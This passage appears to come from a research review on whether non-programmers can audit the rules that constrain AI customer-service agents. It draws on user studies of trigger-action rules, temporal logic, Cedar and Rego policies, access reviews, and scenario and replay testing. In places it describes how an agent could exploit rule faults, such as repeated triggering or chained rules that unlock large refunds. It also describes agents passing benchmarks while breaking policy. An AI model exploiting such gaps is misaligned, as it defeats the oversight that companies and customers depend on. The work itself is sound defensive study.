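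Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, gave non-experts a task similar to an audit. Participants saw eight household scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules, and judged whether the rules, some of which were faulty, would achieve the goal. Rules that used "when" for events and "while" for states were easier for participants to understand than rules that used "if" for both. There was also some evidence that first reading an explanation of how the software repeatedly evaluates its rules helped participants identify faulty ones.

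The word "when" may have helped little, since *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, which reports on 85 non-programmers, found that it may be no better than "if" at helping people tell events from states. In *Language and Temporal Aspects*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2023) asked 11 non-programmers to compose rules while thinking aloud. "As soon as" clearly suggested a moment and "while" a period, but "if" and "when" were ambiguous. That study was small and in Italian, but a company could use "as soon as" and "while" in its rules with almost no effort.

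### Faults in rules that read well

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019) reports the broadest experiment on faulty rules. It identifies ten classes of bug, involving the order of events, timing, and users' wrong expectations. In an online study, 153 participants predicted what a series of rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of these bugs. For most classes, the bug made it harder for participants to predict a rule's behaviour correctly.

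This is a problem for inspection, because predicting what a rule does is normally easier than noticing that it is wrong. If faulty rules are also harder to predict than sound ones, reviewers will tend to misread the rules they most need to understand.

One of the bugs is repeated triggering. Zancanaro and colleagues retell an example in which a rule orders a pizza if the user is less than a mile from a pizza shop. Because the software checks its rules repeatedly, it keeps ordering pizzas as long as the user stays near the shop.

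An agent could trigger the same fault, deliberately or by accident, when it hands out compensation. Suppose a rule allows a $50 certificate if the customer's flight was delayed. The flight still counts as delayed after the agent issues the first certificate, so the rule as written also allows a second and a tenth. To prevent the extra payments, the rule also has to check whether the customer has already received a certificate. Replaying old conversations might not expose the fault, because most customers ask only once.

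Palekar and colleagues collected nine kinds of error from earlier research, several of which have obvious counterparts in enforcement code. In one, people write one rule of a pair and forget the other. For example, they write a rule that turns the lights on at 6 p.m. but none that turns them off at midnight. A company might add a rule that raises its agent's refund limit for a holiday sale but none that lowers it afterward. Someone at home will notice the lights, but the refund limit could stay high for months before anyone used the extra allowance.

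People also forget conditions and actions. Palekar and colleagues describe a rule that turns off the porch light at 11 p.m., which leaves the owner in the dark when she comes home late because she forgot to add "and I am home". Another rule locks the front and back doors at night but not the basement door. The researchers conclude that software can't detect these omissions from the rules alone, because the rules make sense on their own and are wrong only in light of what the owner intended. They suggest comparing a user's rules with those of many other users. A company's written policy is a better basis for comparison, but a person still has to make or check it.

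### Rules that act on one another

People who read rules one at a time can miss faults that arise only when several rules run together. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) gives an example with three rules. The first saves any photo posted on Facebook to a phone's photo library, the second posts any new photo in the library on Instagram, and the third posts any Instagram photo on Facebook. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they trigger one another in an endless loop.

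An agent's rules can form a chain in the same way. Suppose one rule allows refunds over $500 if the case is marked urgent, and another allows the agent to mark a case urgent whenever a customer asks. An auditor could find a clause in the policy to support each rule and approve both. Together, the rules let any customer get a refund over $500 by first asking for the case to be marked urgent.

Rules can also contradict each other. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a user, Bob, who has one rule that locks his door at 7 p.m. and another that unlocks it when he arrives home. If he arrives at 8 p.m., the door unlocks and stays unlocked, though he may think the first rule will lock it again. When two rules apply at the same moment, the software needs a way to choose between them. *Supporting End-User Debugging of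 Trigger-Action Rules for IoT Applications* (Manca, Paternò and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the person who builds a rule can give it a priority. In ToolGuard, a single failed rule blocks the call. A reviewer who doesn't know how the software chooses can't predict the result, however simple the rules are.

McCall and colleagues tested whether people can recognise such patterns. They surveyed 447 American smart-home users, about 83% of whom had no experience in computing. Of these users, 273 looked for problematic patterns. For each pattern, they read a definition and an example, then chose which of four small sets of rules contained it, so someone guessing would be right 25% of the time.

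They did well with simple redundancy, with 83% identifying the set in which different triggers led to the same action. But only 37% identified the set in which one rule could set off another, and 31% did so when the linked rules had opposite effects. Results also depended heavily on the example. In one round 81% recognised a loop, but only 47% did in a second round with different rules. A compliance officer who learned to recognise a fault in a training example may therefore miss it in the company's own rules.

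Confidence again did not reliably indicate ability. Although 58% of participants rated the chain pattern easy or very easy to understand, far fewer could find one. They also had more help than an auditor would, since they knew which pattern to look for and that one of the four sets contained it. However, they typically spent only about 23 minutes on the whole questionnaire, and a compliance officer with a week for the job might do better.

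Participants did not always regard these patterns as faults. Even when rules had opposite effects, only 41% said they would always want to avoid them. Software can list every chain and conflict in a set of rules, but this result suggests that someone who knows the policy should decide which ones the company wants.

### Stating a requirement instead of reading the rules

A compliance officer could also state what must always or never happen and have software check whether the rules guarantee it. McCall and colleagues asked the other 174 participants to do this for household goals by choosing menu options to fill blanks in sentences. Success depended heavily on the sentence and the goal, as these examples show.

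| Goal | Sentence to complete | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Windows closed when it rains | I [always/never] want … | 98% |
| Windows closed when it rains | … and … should [always/never] occur together | 37% |
| Room cooler than 73°F at night | … should [always/never] be active | 62% |
| Room cooler than 73°F at night | Whenever … make sure that … | 0% |
| Dryer off until 5 p.m. | … should [always/never] be active while … | 75% |
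| Dryer off until 5 p.m. | … should [always/never] happen within … after … | 12% |

The 37% result comes from the wording of the sentence participants had to complete, which could express the goal only with "never". Participants who chose "never" could write that open windows and rain should never occur together, and 89% of them completed the sentence correctly. Everyone who chose "always" got it wrong. Taken literally, the plausible answer "Closed windows and rain should always occur together" also requires rain whenever the windows are closed.

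A compliance officer could easily make the same mistake with the rule "refunds and approvals should always occur together". Taken literally, the rule is violated when a manager approves a refund that the customer then declines. The officer probably means that no refund should occur without an approval.

The researchers gave participants the goal, so the errors came mostly from putting it into the required form rather than from deciding what the policy was. In a separate task, participants chose a suitable sentence from a list of nine. When the goal was fairly simple, 91% succeeded, compared with 71% when it involved a time limit.

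These errors matter because software that checks rules against a wrong requirement can report success. A company that wants its staff to write requirements this way should first test the sentences on them, using goals whose right answer it already knows. It could then drop the sentences that people often get wrong.

### From a wrong result to the faulty rule

Non-programmers do better when somebody has already located the fault. McCall and colleagues gave the 273 participants in the pattern survey some sets of rules with one faulty rule and told them which one it was. In two of the three scenarios, 80% and 84% repaired the rules. In the third, where the house was never supposed to get warmer than 72 degrees, 53% did. Some participants also received a description of the home at the moment of failure or a full record of the events leading up to it, but the extra information made no significant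 difference.

Finding the fault is harder. Zhang and colleagues had 30 people spend a total of 84 hours correcting nearly right rules in a simulated home. One set of rules kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep. Participants had to see the problem happen, work out which rule caused it, and change the rules. Those without special tools often failed.

Even describing the fault can be difficult. In a pilot study, people who saw the shade open at the wrong time often didn't know whether to correct the action "open the shade" or "close the shade". A compliance officer who sees the agent pay a forbidden refund may be equally unsure whether a rule that allows refunds is too broad or a rule that blocks them is too narrow. The officer can leave that question to a programmer and report only which refund was wrong and why.

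But Zhang and colleagues' participants knew that something was wrong and could watch it happen. An auditor who reads the rules before the agent goes into service has neither advantage, so these results probably overstate what the same people would find just by reading the rules.

### What a visual flow shows

Many business processes run on low-code tools, in which people build software by arranging visual blocks and filling in forms instead of writing program text. Robotic process automation is a related technique in which software operates existing programs as a clerk would, by clicking buttons and typing into fields. A company could use either to control what an agent may do. For example, it could make the agent send every refund request through a flow like this (an illustration):

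```
Refund request
  -> Look up order
  -> Is the amount over $500?
       no  -> Pay refund
       yes -> Ask manager
                approved -> Pay refund
                refused  -> Reject request
```

Some things are easier to see in the diagram than in Python. A reader can follow the order of the steps and trace each branch to its end without knowing what indentation or `not` means. A compliance officer who knows the refund process may also notice that no step checks where the money goes.

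However, the diagram is only an outline. The builder sets the details in forms that a reader has to open block by block, and some of them can change the verdict:

- The comparison in a branch may treat a refund of exactly $500 either way, and it may ignore the currency.
- If the order lookup fails or the manager doesn't reply, the flow may stop, try again or continue to the payment.
- A connector, the component that links the flow to another system, uses a particular account. If that is an administrator's account, the flow can make payments that the employee who started it could not.
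- Someone may be able to edit the flow after the audit, or switch it off.
- The agent may be able to reach the payment system by another route that bypasses the flow.

With robotic process automation, an auditor should also ask how the software recognises the fields on a screen. If an update moves the "amount" field, the robot may read the wrong number. These points are based on how such tools work rather than on measurements of what reviewers miss. An auditor who checks them all could still overlook a missing clause.

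Even a block meant to enforce the policy may be inactive, as Langflow's ToolGuard component is when its checks are switched off. Block labels can also be misleading, just as function names can. A language model that builds the flow may label a block "Check refund destination" when the block only checks that the destination field isn't empty.

### How people look for faults in a flow

In *How end-user programmers debug visual web-based programs*, Kuttal, Sarma and colleagues (2019) watched 16 students try to find and fix faults in visual flows. The students came from fields such as finance, engineering and the social sciences. They had used at least one web language but had no computer science background beyond what their degrees required. They worked with Yahoo! Pipes, a tool that let people combine data from different websites by connecting blocks with wires, until it closed in 2015.

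The students spent 73% of their time searching the flow, the help pages and other websites for clues to what was wrong and how to fix it. Kuttal and colleagues point out that blocks in such tools hide the underlying code and the sources of bugs. A compliance officer can therefore expect to spend much of an audit finding out what the blocks do, even if the diagram is clear.

Some of the faults lay outside the flow. A website might have disappeared or stopped supplying data in the right format, although the diagram looked the same. Yahoo! Pipes reported some of these problems but gave no message for other bugs, and the messages it did give could be baffling. One read "root element must be well-formed". In an extension that half of the students used, the researchers replaced it with "Website does not contain RSS feed" (RSS is a standard format for news and updates). An approved refund flow could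 fail in the same way if another department renamed a field in the order database.

The study was small, and its participants repaired flows rather than audited them. They also had little reason to know what the flows were for, whereas a compliance officer would know the refund process well. That knowledge should help the officer notice missing steps, but it won't show what the flow does when a lookup fails.

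The tools catch few of these errors. Palekar and colleagues tested eight trigger-action platforms in January 2019, including Microsoft Flow and Zapier, which businesses use to connect their software. Both allowed six of the nine kinds of error, including conflicts between rules, chains and missing actions. The other three were impossible only because the platforms lacked the necessary features. Only two of the eight platforms, Stringify and SmartRules, deliberately prevented any errors, and they blocked only rules that combined two events or two states. The platforms may have improved since then, but an auditor still shouldn't treat the fact that a tool accepted a flow as evidence that the flow is right.

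## Checking formal policies and access rules

A formal language has an exact mathematical meaning, so its rules determine what the software will do even when two of them apply at once. The experiments don't show that such rules are interpretable to people who have to judge whether a rule is right, although researchers often describe them that way. In the most direct experiment, participants judged fewer than half of the rules correctly, and an English translation did not significantly help.

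Access rules, which determine who may open which file or use which system, are usually simpler. Of the things managers already have to approve, they are the most similar to enforcement code, so there is some evidence from workplaces as well as from experiments.

### A rule about the order of events

The most common form of temporal logic, linear temporal logic, treats events as a series of steps and adds four main operators to "and", "or" and "not".

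| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x is true now and at every later step |
| F(x) | x is true now or at some later step |
| X(x) | x is true at the next step |
| x U y | y is true at some step, and x is true at every step before it |

Suppose a policy forbids refunds until a manager has approved them. A model might write (an illustration):

```
(not refund) U approval
```

The conversation satisfies the formula if the manager approves at step 2 and the agent pays at step 3, but not if the agent pays first. Both results are right, and the formula looks like a direct translation of the policy.

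But a conversation in which a customer only asks about opening hours also breaks this rule, because the operator U requires an approval at some point. The formula also doesn't limit what happens after the first approval, so the agent could then pay ten refunds. An English version such as "no refund until approval" would hide both problems.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits. For example, `G[470,491](z < 1.69)` requires the quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. That expression comes from published research on learning rules from data.

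### How well people judged the rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots in a game of capture the flag. The blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and a set of STL constraints on the blue robots' movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet the constraints.

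The study tested validation, which means checking whether the constraints achieved their purpose. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and 13 of the 62 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. After an explanation of the notation and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

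On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the cases were valid, so someone who approved every set of constraints without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw the constraints as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their mistakes. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though their scores varied a lot.

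The most worrying result for an audit is that participants tended to judge a rule correct whether or not it was, which Siu and colleagues call affirmation bias. Most of their answers were right when the constraints were valid, but most were wrong when the constraints allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A compliance officer could make the same mistake by checking a refund rule against an ordinary refund.

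Participants' confidence was again almost useless for judging whether their answers were right. They were only very slightly more confident when they were right. Those familiar with formal methods were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

Siu and colleagues also searched a research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited social science to support the claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors. A search of one database could have missed some tests, but so little testing is striking for a claim that often appears in titles and abstracts.

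*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) calls evaluation by non-experts a central challenge and proposes two aids: a short explanation that links each part of a formula to the original requirement, and a timeline that shows the order of events. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lists a study with human users as future work.

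### Making people work through examples

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would judge a rule better if they had to explore it first. They recruited 55 people, again mostly from the general public. In a simpler game, one robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near its opponents. Each participant judged ten sets of constraints as either valid or invalid.

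A control group gave answers without drawing paths. The other two groups had to draw robot paths that obeyed the constraints. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid" and one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the constraints.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the constraints only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
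| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences among the groups were not significant. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent, with little or no benefit in a single session.

Some of the rise from 45% in the first experiment to 65% in the second may be due to easier guessing, because random guessing gives 33% with the first experiment's three answers and 50% with the second's two. If participants either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew about 18% of the answers in the first experiment and 30% in the second. This comparison is rough because participants in the first experiment favoured "valid" instead of guessing evenly, and the second analysis excluded eight people who had given up.

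Affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in the second experiment, where accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the constraints were valid. But Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed another group's data on linear temporal logic, and they cite earlier evidence of it among computer scientists reading a different formal language. A company should plan for the bias without assuming that every reviewer will show it.

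The paths participants drew help explain their mistakes. When the constraints were faulty, participants who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the constraints. They understood the constraints well enough to produce examples, but had presumably looked only at examples in which the robot won.

One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. An auditor could likewise ask how an agent could deliberately violate the policy without breaking the rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases. They also suggest testing whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, whose work already involves finding edge cases, would do better than laypeople or experts in formal methods.

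### What trained readers misunderstand

People who have studied temporal logic still misread it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a speaker introducing the notation at a research talk made a mistake that nobody in the audience noticed. They asked students from a university logic course and researchers who had used the notation before to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

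| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year | 24% | 47% |

An auditor mostly needs to read formulas, which was the easier task. But the formulas tested were very short, and the questions covered only their meaning. Deciding whether a formula correctly expresses a policy is harder.

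Many of the reading errors involved the operator U. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 in the later group, treated "x U y" as true even if y never happens. They would have missed the first problem in the refund formula above.

Another common error was to assume that a formula without G applies at every step. For example, `refund => X(receipt)` requires a receipt after a refund only if the refund happens at the first step. To cover every refund, the formula has to be `G(refund => X(receipt))`. Omitting G was also the most common mistake when people wrote formulas. In enforcement code, this mistake would produce a rule that looks right but almost never applies.

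People with less training made more mistakes when describing formulas. In Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, students who prepared with only a textbook described 48% of formulas incorrectly. After a lecture, they got 39% wrong on a harder set of questions. Even participants at a research symposium on temporal logic got about 20% wrong.

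Novices' errors may also become more dangerous when formulas involve time. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), about 7% of novices' formulas in simpler logics were too permissive, an error that leads to false allows. The share rose to about 15% for formulas that involved time or words such as "all" and "some".

*Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game in which temporal formulas determine when players can cast spells, and argues, more optimistically, that the core concepts are easy to grasp. They may well be, and such a game could be a good introduction for compliance officers, but most of the students in these studies had grasped the basic concepts and still made mistakes.

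### How permissions and bans combine

Most access rules concern a single request, so a reader doesn't have to imagine a whole series of events. The main difficulty is working out the result when several rules apply. Cedar, a language that Amazon developed for access rules, has two kinds of rule. A `permit` allows a request and a `forbid` bans it. These two rules control an agent's refunds (an illustration):

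```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"support",
    action == Action::"refund",
    resource
) when { resource.amount <= 500 };

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"refund",
    resource
) when { resource.pay_to != resource.paid_from };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what the request concerns, here the refund. The first rule permits the support agent to pay refunds of up to $500. The second forbids anyone from sending a refund to an account other than the one that paid (`!=` means "is not equal to"). Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does, regardless of the order of the rules.

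| Refund | `permit` applies | `forbid` applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 to the original card | Yes | No | Allow |
| $80 to another card | Yes | Yes | Block |
| $800 to the original card | No | No | Block |

The last two refunds are both denied, one because a rule forbids it and the other only because no rule permits it. If somebody later adds a `permit` for loyal customers with no limit on the amount, an $800 refund to a loyal customer's original card will go through. If the policy sets a firm limit of $500, the rules need a `forbid` for refunds above that amount.

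Missing data can also disable a ban. If a refund record has no `pay_to` field, Cedar can't evaluate the second rule and skips it. The first rule still applies, so the agent can pay the refund. Cedar's checker can catch this before the rules go into service, but the company has to describe its data fields and run the checker.

In Rego, the access language in the patient-records example, the same policy could look like this:

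```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.amount <= 500
    not deny
}

deny if input.pay_to != input.paid_from
```

Rego has no built-in rule that a ban overrides a permission. The word `deny` is just a name the author chose, and the ban works only because the `allow` rule includes the line `not deny`. If somebody adds a second `allow` rule without that line, the ban won't affect it. If the `pay_to` field is missing, the refund goes through, as it does in Cedar, because the comparison fails and `deny` is not true. A reviewer who knows one language could easily misread the other.

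### What people expect when rules conflict

Systems can resolve conflicts between access rules in different ways, and the choice affects how many mistakes people make. In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) had 54 students from technical subjects change file permissions for an imaginary music department. None of the students had been a system administrator.

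In one task, a teaching assistant called Jana needed to edit a file. She belonged to one group that had permission to edit it and another that was banned from doing so. Many participants added a permission for Jana herself, and many of them wrongly assumed that they had finished. In Windows, the group's ban still overrode her individual permission.

The researchers compared this with a method in which the more specific rule wins, so a permission for Jana overrides a ban on her group. They also replaced the usual Windows screen with an Expandable Grid, which lists files down the side and people across the top. The colour of each cell shows whether that person can actually use that file. The table gives the share of tasks that participants completed correctly.

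| Screen and method | All six tasks | Jana's task | Kent's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, more specific rule wins | 70% | 89% | 50% |
| Grid, Windows method | 42% | 11% | 88% |
| Windows screen and method | 33% | 44% | 78% |

Kent's task reversed the usual problem, because a ban on a group was supposed to override his own permissions. The new method left those permissions in force, and half of its users failed to correct this. Unlike Jana, Kent would have no reason to report the error. Letting bans override permissions, as Cedar does, is therefore safer for enforcement code, even though it made some tasks harder.

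An earlier experiment was more favourable to the grid itself. *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) reports a test with 36 people in which the grid vastly outperformed the Windows XP screen on a broad range of tasks. The grid shows the combined effect of all the rules, so people don't have to work it out (CERIAS, *Expandable Grids*). In the 2009 experiment, which concentrated on conflicts, the grid alone added only about eight percentage points.

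Participants in both experiments wrote or changed permissions, whereas an auditor only has to notice what is wrong, and the grid may help more with that. A grid would be harder to draw for an agent, because a verdict can depend on an amount, a date or something the customer said. Each cell could show the verdict for only one chosen example, though software can analyse some access rules across all possible requests.

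### Managers who already review permissions

Many companies must regularly check that their employees still need the access they have, partly because of laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley and HIPAA. In these access reviews, a department head or other manager goes through a list of permissions and confirms or revokes each one. The managers know the business but often have no background in security, so they are in much the same position as a compliance officer reviewing generated rules.

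In practice, reviewers seem to catch few unnecessary permissions. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, asked ten specialists how many permissions in medium and large organisations were unnecessary, and their average estimate was 22.8%. In a company case the paper cites, reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they checked. If that company was typical and every revocation was correct, the reviewers caught only about one in twenty unnecessary permissions. This figure is rough because the estimate and the case come from different sources.

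People can do much better under easier conditions. Baumer and colleagues asked 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, to review 160 permissions for a fictitious marketing department. Half of the permissions were unnecessary, and a one-page description of each team's work gave enough information to identify them. After the review, 21.6% of the remaining permissions were unnecessary, down from 50%. Judging from the published averages, the students seem to have revoked about three-quarters of the unnecessary permissions and about one in eight of the legitimate ones.

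The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per permission. A manager at a real company may face obscure permission names, unfamiliar systems and colleagues who will complain if they lose access, none of which affected the students. Keeping a permission is also the easy choice for a busy manager. One specialist who required reviewers to write a note about each permission recalled that one of them entered only question marks.

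The experiment also tested whether the default answer mattered. For a third of the students, the software preselected "accept" for every permission, and for another third it preselected "reject". The rest had to choose each answer themselves. Students who started with "reject" revoked more permissions, but their decisions were no more accurate.

Better screens have had modest effects too. Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and found that the main difficulties were scale, technical complexity, frequent reviews, human error and exceptional cases. They then designed a screen called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. (The number is 430 in Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*.) AuthzMap made people faster in five of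 seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another.

In an access review, a question such as "Does Maria still need the payroll files?" concerns one person and one system, and her manager can probably answer it. Auditing enforcement code is harder in this respect because a rule covers many possible cases, so no single question like this can settle whether the rule is right.

### Whether business rules are easier

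The temporal-logic experiments may have been too hard to be a fair test of readable rules. Participants had to consider every path a robot might take in a game they had just learned. A rule that blocks refunds over $500 takes much less effort to check, and a compliance officer would know the policy behind it. Siu and colleagues don't apply their accuracy figures directly to real work.

This is a good objection to using 45% or 65% as a forecast, but it gives weaker support to the claim that formal rules are readable. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of a rule's length or nesting, although none of their rules was as simple as a one-line refund limit. Some business rules depend on the order of events, such as a requirement that the customer confirm a cancellation before the agent carries it out. Even a simple rule can be wrong because of another rule or a missing field, as the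 refund examples show.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask compliance officers to check rules written in Cedar, Python or English against a real policy, such as the airline's 43 requirements. Half of the rules would be correct, and half would contain faults that models actually produce. Some clauses of the policy would have no rule. Programmers would review the same material for comparison.

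The researchers would need to score the correct and faulty rules separately, because a reviewer who approved every rule would score 50% on the two combined. They should also separate rules about a single request from rules about a sequence of events. If compliance officers caught most of the faults in the single-request rules, a company could reasonably let them check those rules alone and get help with the rest.

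## Checking what the rules do instead of what they say

A department head can usually say whether an employee still needs the payroll files without reading the rule that grants access. Domain experts can audit enforcement code in the same way. They look at concrete cases, such as a particular customer's refund request, and decide whether the policy permits the agent's tool call. Software runs the code on the same cases and lists those where the result differs from the expert's decision.

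Checking how the rules handle specific cases lets experts use their knowledge of the business without having to read code, which non-programmers do badly. But the result in one case proves nothing about other cases, so the source of the cases matters a lot. The expert can write them, or they can come from past conversations or a program's search. Nobody seems to have tested compliance officers on any of these procedures. The evidence comes from studies of household rules, spreadsheets and program code, and from trials that involved no people.

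### Scenarios with expected verdicts

A scenario describes one tool call, the facts around it and the verdict that the policy requires. The expert writes it in ordinary language, preferably before seeing any output from the code, to reduce the risk of affirmation bias. A programmer or a purpose-built form turns the facts into data, and the software runs the rules on that data.

Suppose the airline's expert starts with a customer who booked an economy ticket three days ago, wants to cancel because her plans changed, and has confirmed that she wants to cancel. The expert then changes one or two facts at a time. The table compares the policy with the faulty Python rule that checks only whether the customer has insurance.

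| Facts | Policy | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| She has no insurance | Block | Block |
| Her insurance covers a change of plans | Allow | Allow |
| Her insurance covers only illness | Block | **Allow** |
| Her insurance covers only illness, but she booked 20 hours ago | Allow | Allow |
| Her insurance covers a change of plans, but she has not confirmed | Block | Block |

The expert can find the fault from the third row without reading any Python. Scenarios can also expose omissions, because the expert can write one for any clause of the policy, whether or not a rule implements it. The verdicts can differ even when the code is correct, because the expert may have misremembered the policy or whoever entered the facts may have made a mistake.

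Each rule needs some test scenarios that it should block and some that it should allow. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) describe PolicyGuard, a contract-review system unrelated to Kang and colleagues' system of the same name. For each rule, they rewrite an acceptable contract passage so that it breaks the company's policy, confirm the violation by hand, and check whether the system flags it. If it doesn't, a language model repairs the rule. These tests find only missed violations, so a rule that flagged every contract would pass them all. The original passage, which the rule should allow, would make a good second test.

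A language model can also propose the scenarios and let a person decide what should happen in each. Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) tested this approach, called test-driven clarification, with 15 programmers. The system generates several candidate programs, prompts the user to say whether a particular input should give a particular output, and discards the candidates that don't fit the answer. Programmers who worked this way were significantly more likely to judge generated code correctly, and they found the work less demanding. A compliance officer could answer the same kind of question about a refund, but the study didn't test non-programmers.

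Ferdowsi and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to spreadsheets with ColDeco, a tool for inspecting formulas and code written by a model. It splits a calculation into intermediate columns and picks out a few rows that show the program's different behaviours. In their study, 24 participants had to decide whether generated programs were correct. They found both features useful and preferred to have them together, but wanted to know how the tool chose the rows. An auditor could use a similar table, with a row for each tool call and columns such as "booked within 24 hours" and "insurance covers the reason". But as the ratings for Pista showed, finding a tool useful is weak evidence that it helps people catch errors.

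### How many scenarios are enough

Suppose a defect gives the wrong verdict in 1% of cases. A scenario chosen at random misses it 99% of the time, so the chance that at least one of *n* scenarios hits it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a defect causes a wrong verdict in 1% of calls, an expert who checks 50 scenarios has about a 39% chance of seeing it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 scenarios, or about ten hours of work at two minutes each. If the agent made 2,000 such calls a day, the defect would produce 20 wrong verdicts a day. For a defect that shows in one case in a thousand, a 95% chance would take 2,995 scenarios.

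These figures hold only if the expert always gives the right verdict. An expert who recognises a wrong verdict only 80% of the time would need 373 scenarios instead of 299 to reach 95%.

Choosing scenarios deliberately works much better. The cancellation passage depends on five facts: whether the customer booked within 24 hours, whether the airline cancelled, which of three cabins she booked, whether she has insurance that covers her reason for cancelling, insurance that doesn't, or none, and whether she has confirmed. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Only two of them reveal the insurance fault, but an expert who judges all 72 is certain to encounter it. A program can generate the combinations, so the expert only has to judge them. The program should also add cases at the limits, such as a booking made exactly 24 hours ago.

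The result depends on who lists the facts. If the list records only whether the customer has insurance, none of the 48 combinations reveals the fault. A model that misread the clause when it wrote the rule could easily make such a list, and the expert would then give 48 correct verdicts and approve faulty code. So the person who knows the policy should list the facts that matter before seeing the model's version.

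### Replay over past actions

Replay tests the rules on what the agent has already done. The company records conversations and tool calls, ideally before the rules are in force. Software goes through each recording in order and flags the calls that the rules would have blocked. It doesn't carry out the calls again, so no customer is affected. The expert then looks at the flagged calls and says which ones the policy permits.

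Yu and colleagues automated part of this. They replay only conversations in which the agent completed its task correctly according to the benchmark, and count the blocked calls for each pair of rule and tool. If a rule would have blocked at least 90% of the successful calls to a tool, the software reports it for repair. The reversed rule about overdue bills met that threshold for payment requests, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 (95.9%), but it would have blocked none of the 44 calls to `resume_line`.

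About half of the 96 successful conversations included a payment request, so the rule would have interfered with much of the agent's legitimate work. Anyone from the billing department who saw a few of the 47 blocked requests would have recognised the mistake. Counting by tool also shows which part of the rule to repair. Deleting the whole rule would have removed the check on `resume_line`, which was worth keeping.

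If the threshold were 100% instead of 90%, the test would have missed this rule, because two payment requests got through. Yu and colleagues point out that a test this strict could report a fault on a few recordings and then stop reporting it as more came in.

But percentages can't replace looking at the calls. On the airline tasks, the rules would have blocked five of the six bookings and 31 of the 43 flight changes in successful conversations. Most of these blocks came from the confirmation rule, which doesn't let the agent make a second change after the customer has said "yes" only once. On a strict reading of the policy, the rule was right. The ban on changing basic economy flights also blocked permitted cabin changes, but it never reached the 90% line. An expert should therefore see a sample of blocked calls for every combination of rule and tool, including those with low percentages.

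### Why replay finds false blocks more easily than false allows

Recordings of successful conversations provide a rough check for rules that block too much. The customer got what the task called for, so a rule that would have stopped the agent is suspect. The recordings provide no similar check for false allows, because they don't mark the calls that should have been blocked.

The figure of 0 out of 44 for `resume_line` could mean that the rule is correct and none of the customers had unpaid bills. It could also mean that the rule can never block anything, like the email rule that looked up `recipient` when the tool had `recipients`. To find out which, the company needs calls that the rule should block. It could replay conversations that led to complaints or reversed payments, or take permitted calls and change one fact, such as the account that receives the refund. Replay alone can't reveal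 a clause that has no rule, because such a clause produces no verdicts.

The answer key is also unreliable in the other direction, because a conversation can pass even when the agent breaks a rule. In the retail tests, 52 of the unguarded agent's 239 successful conversations contained at least one change that broke the hand-written rules. A conversation counted as successful if the final records were right, and an agent can get the records right without asking the customer first.

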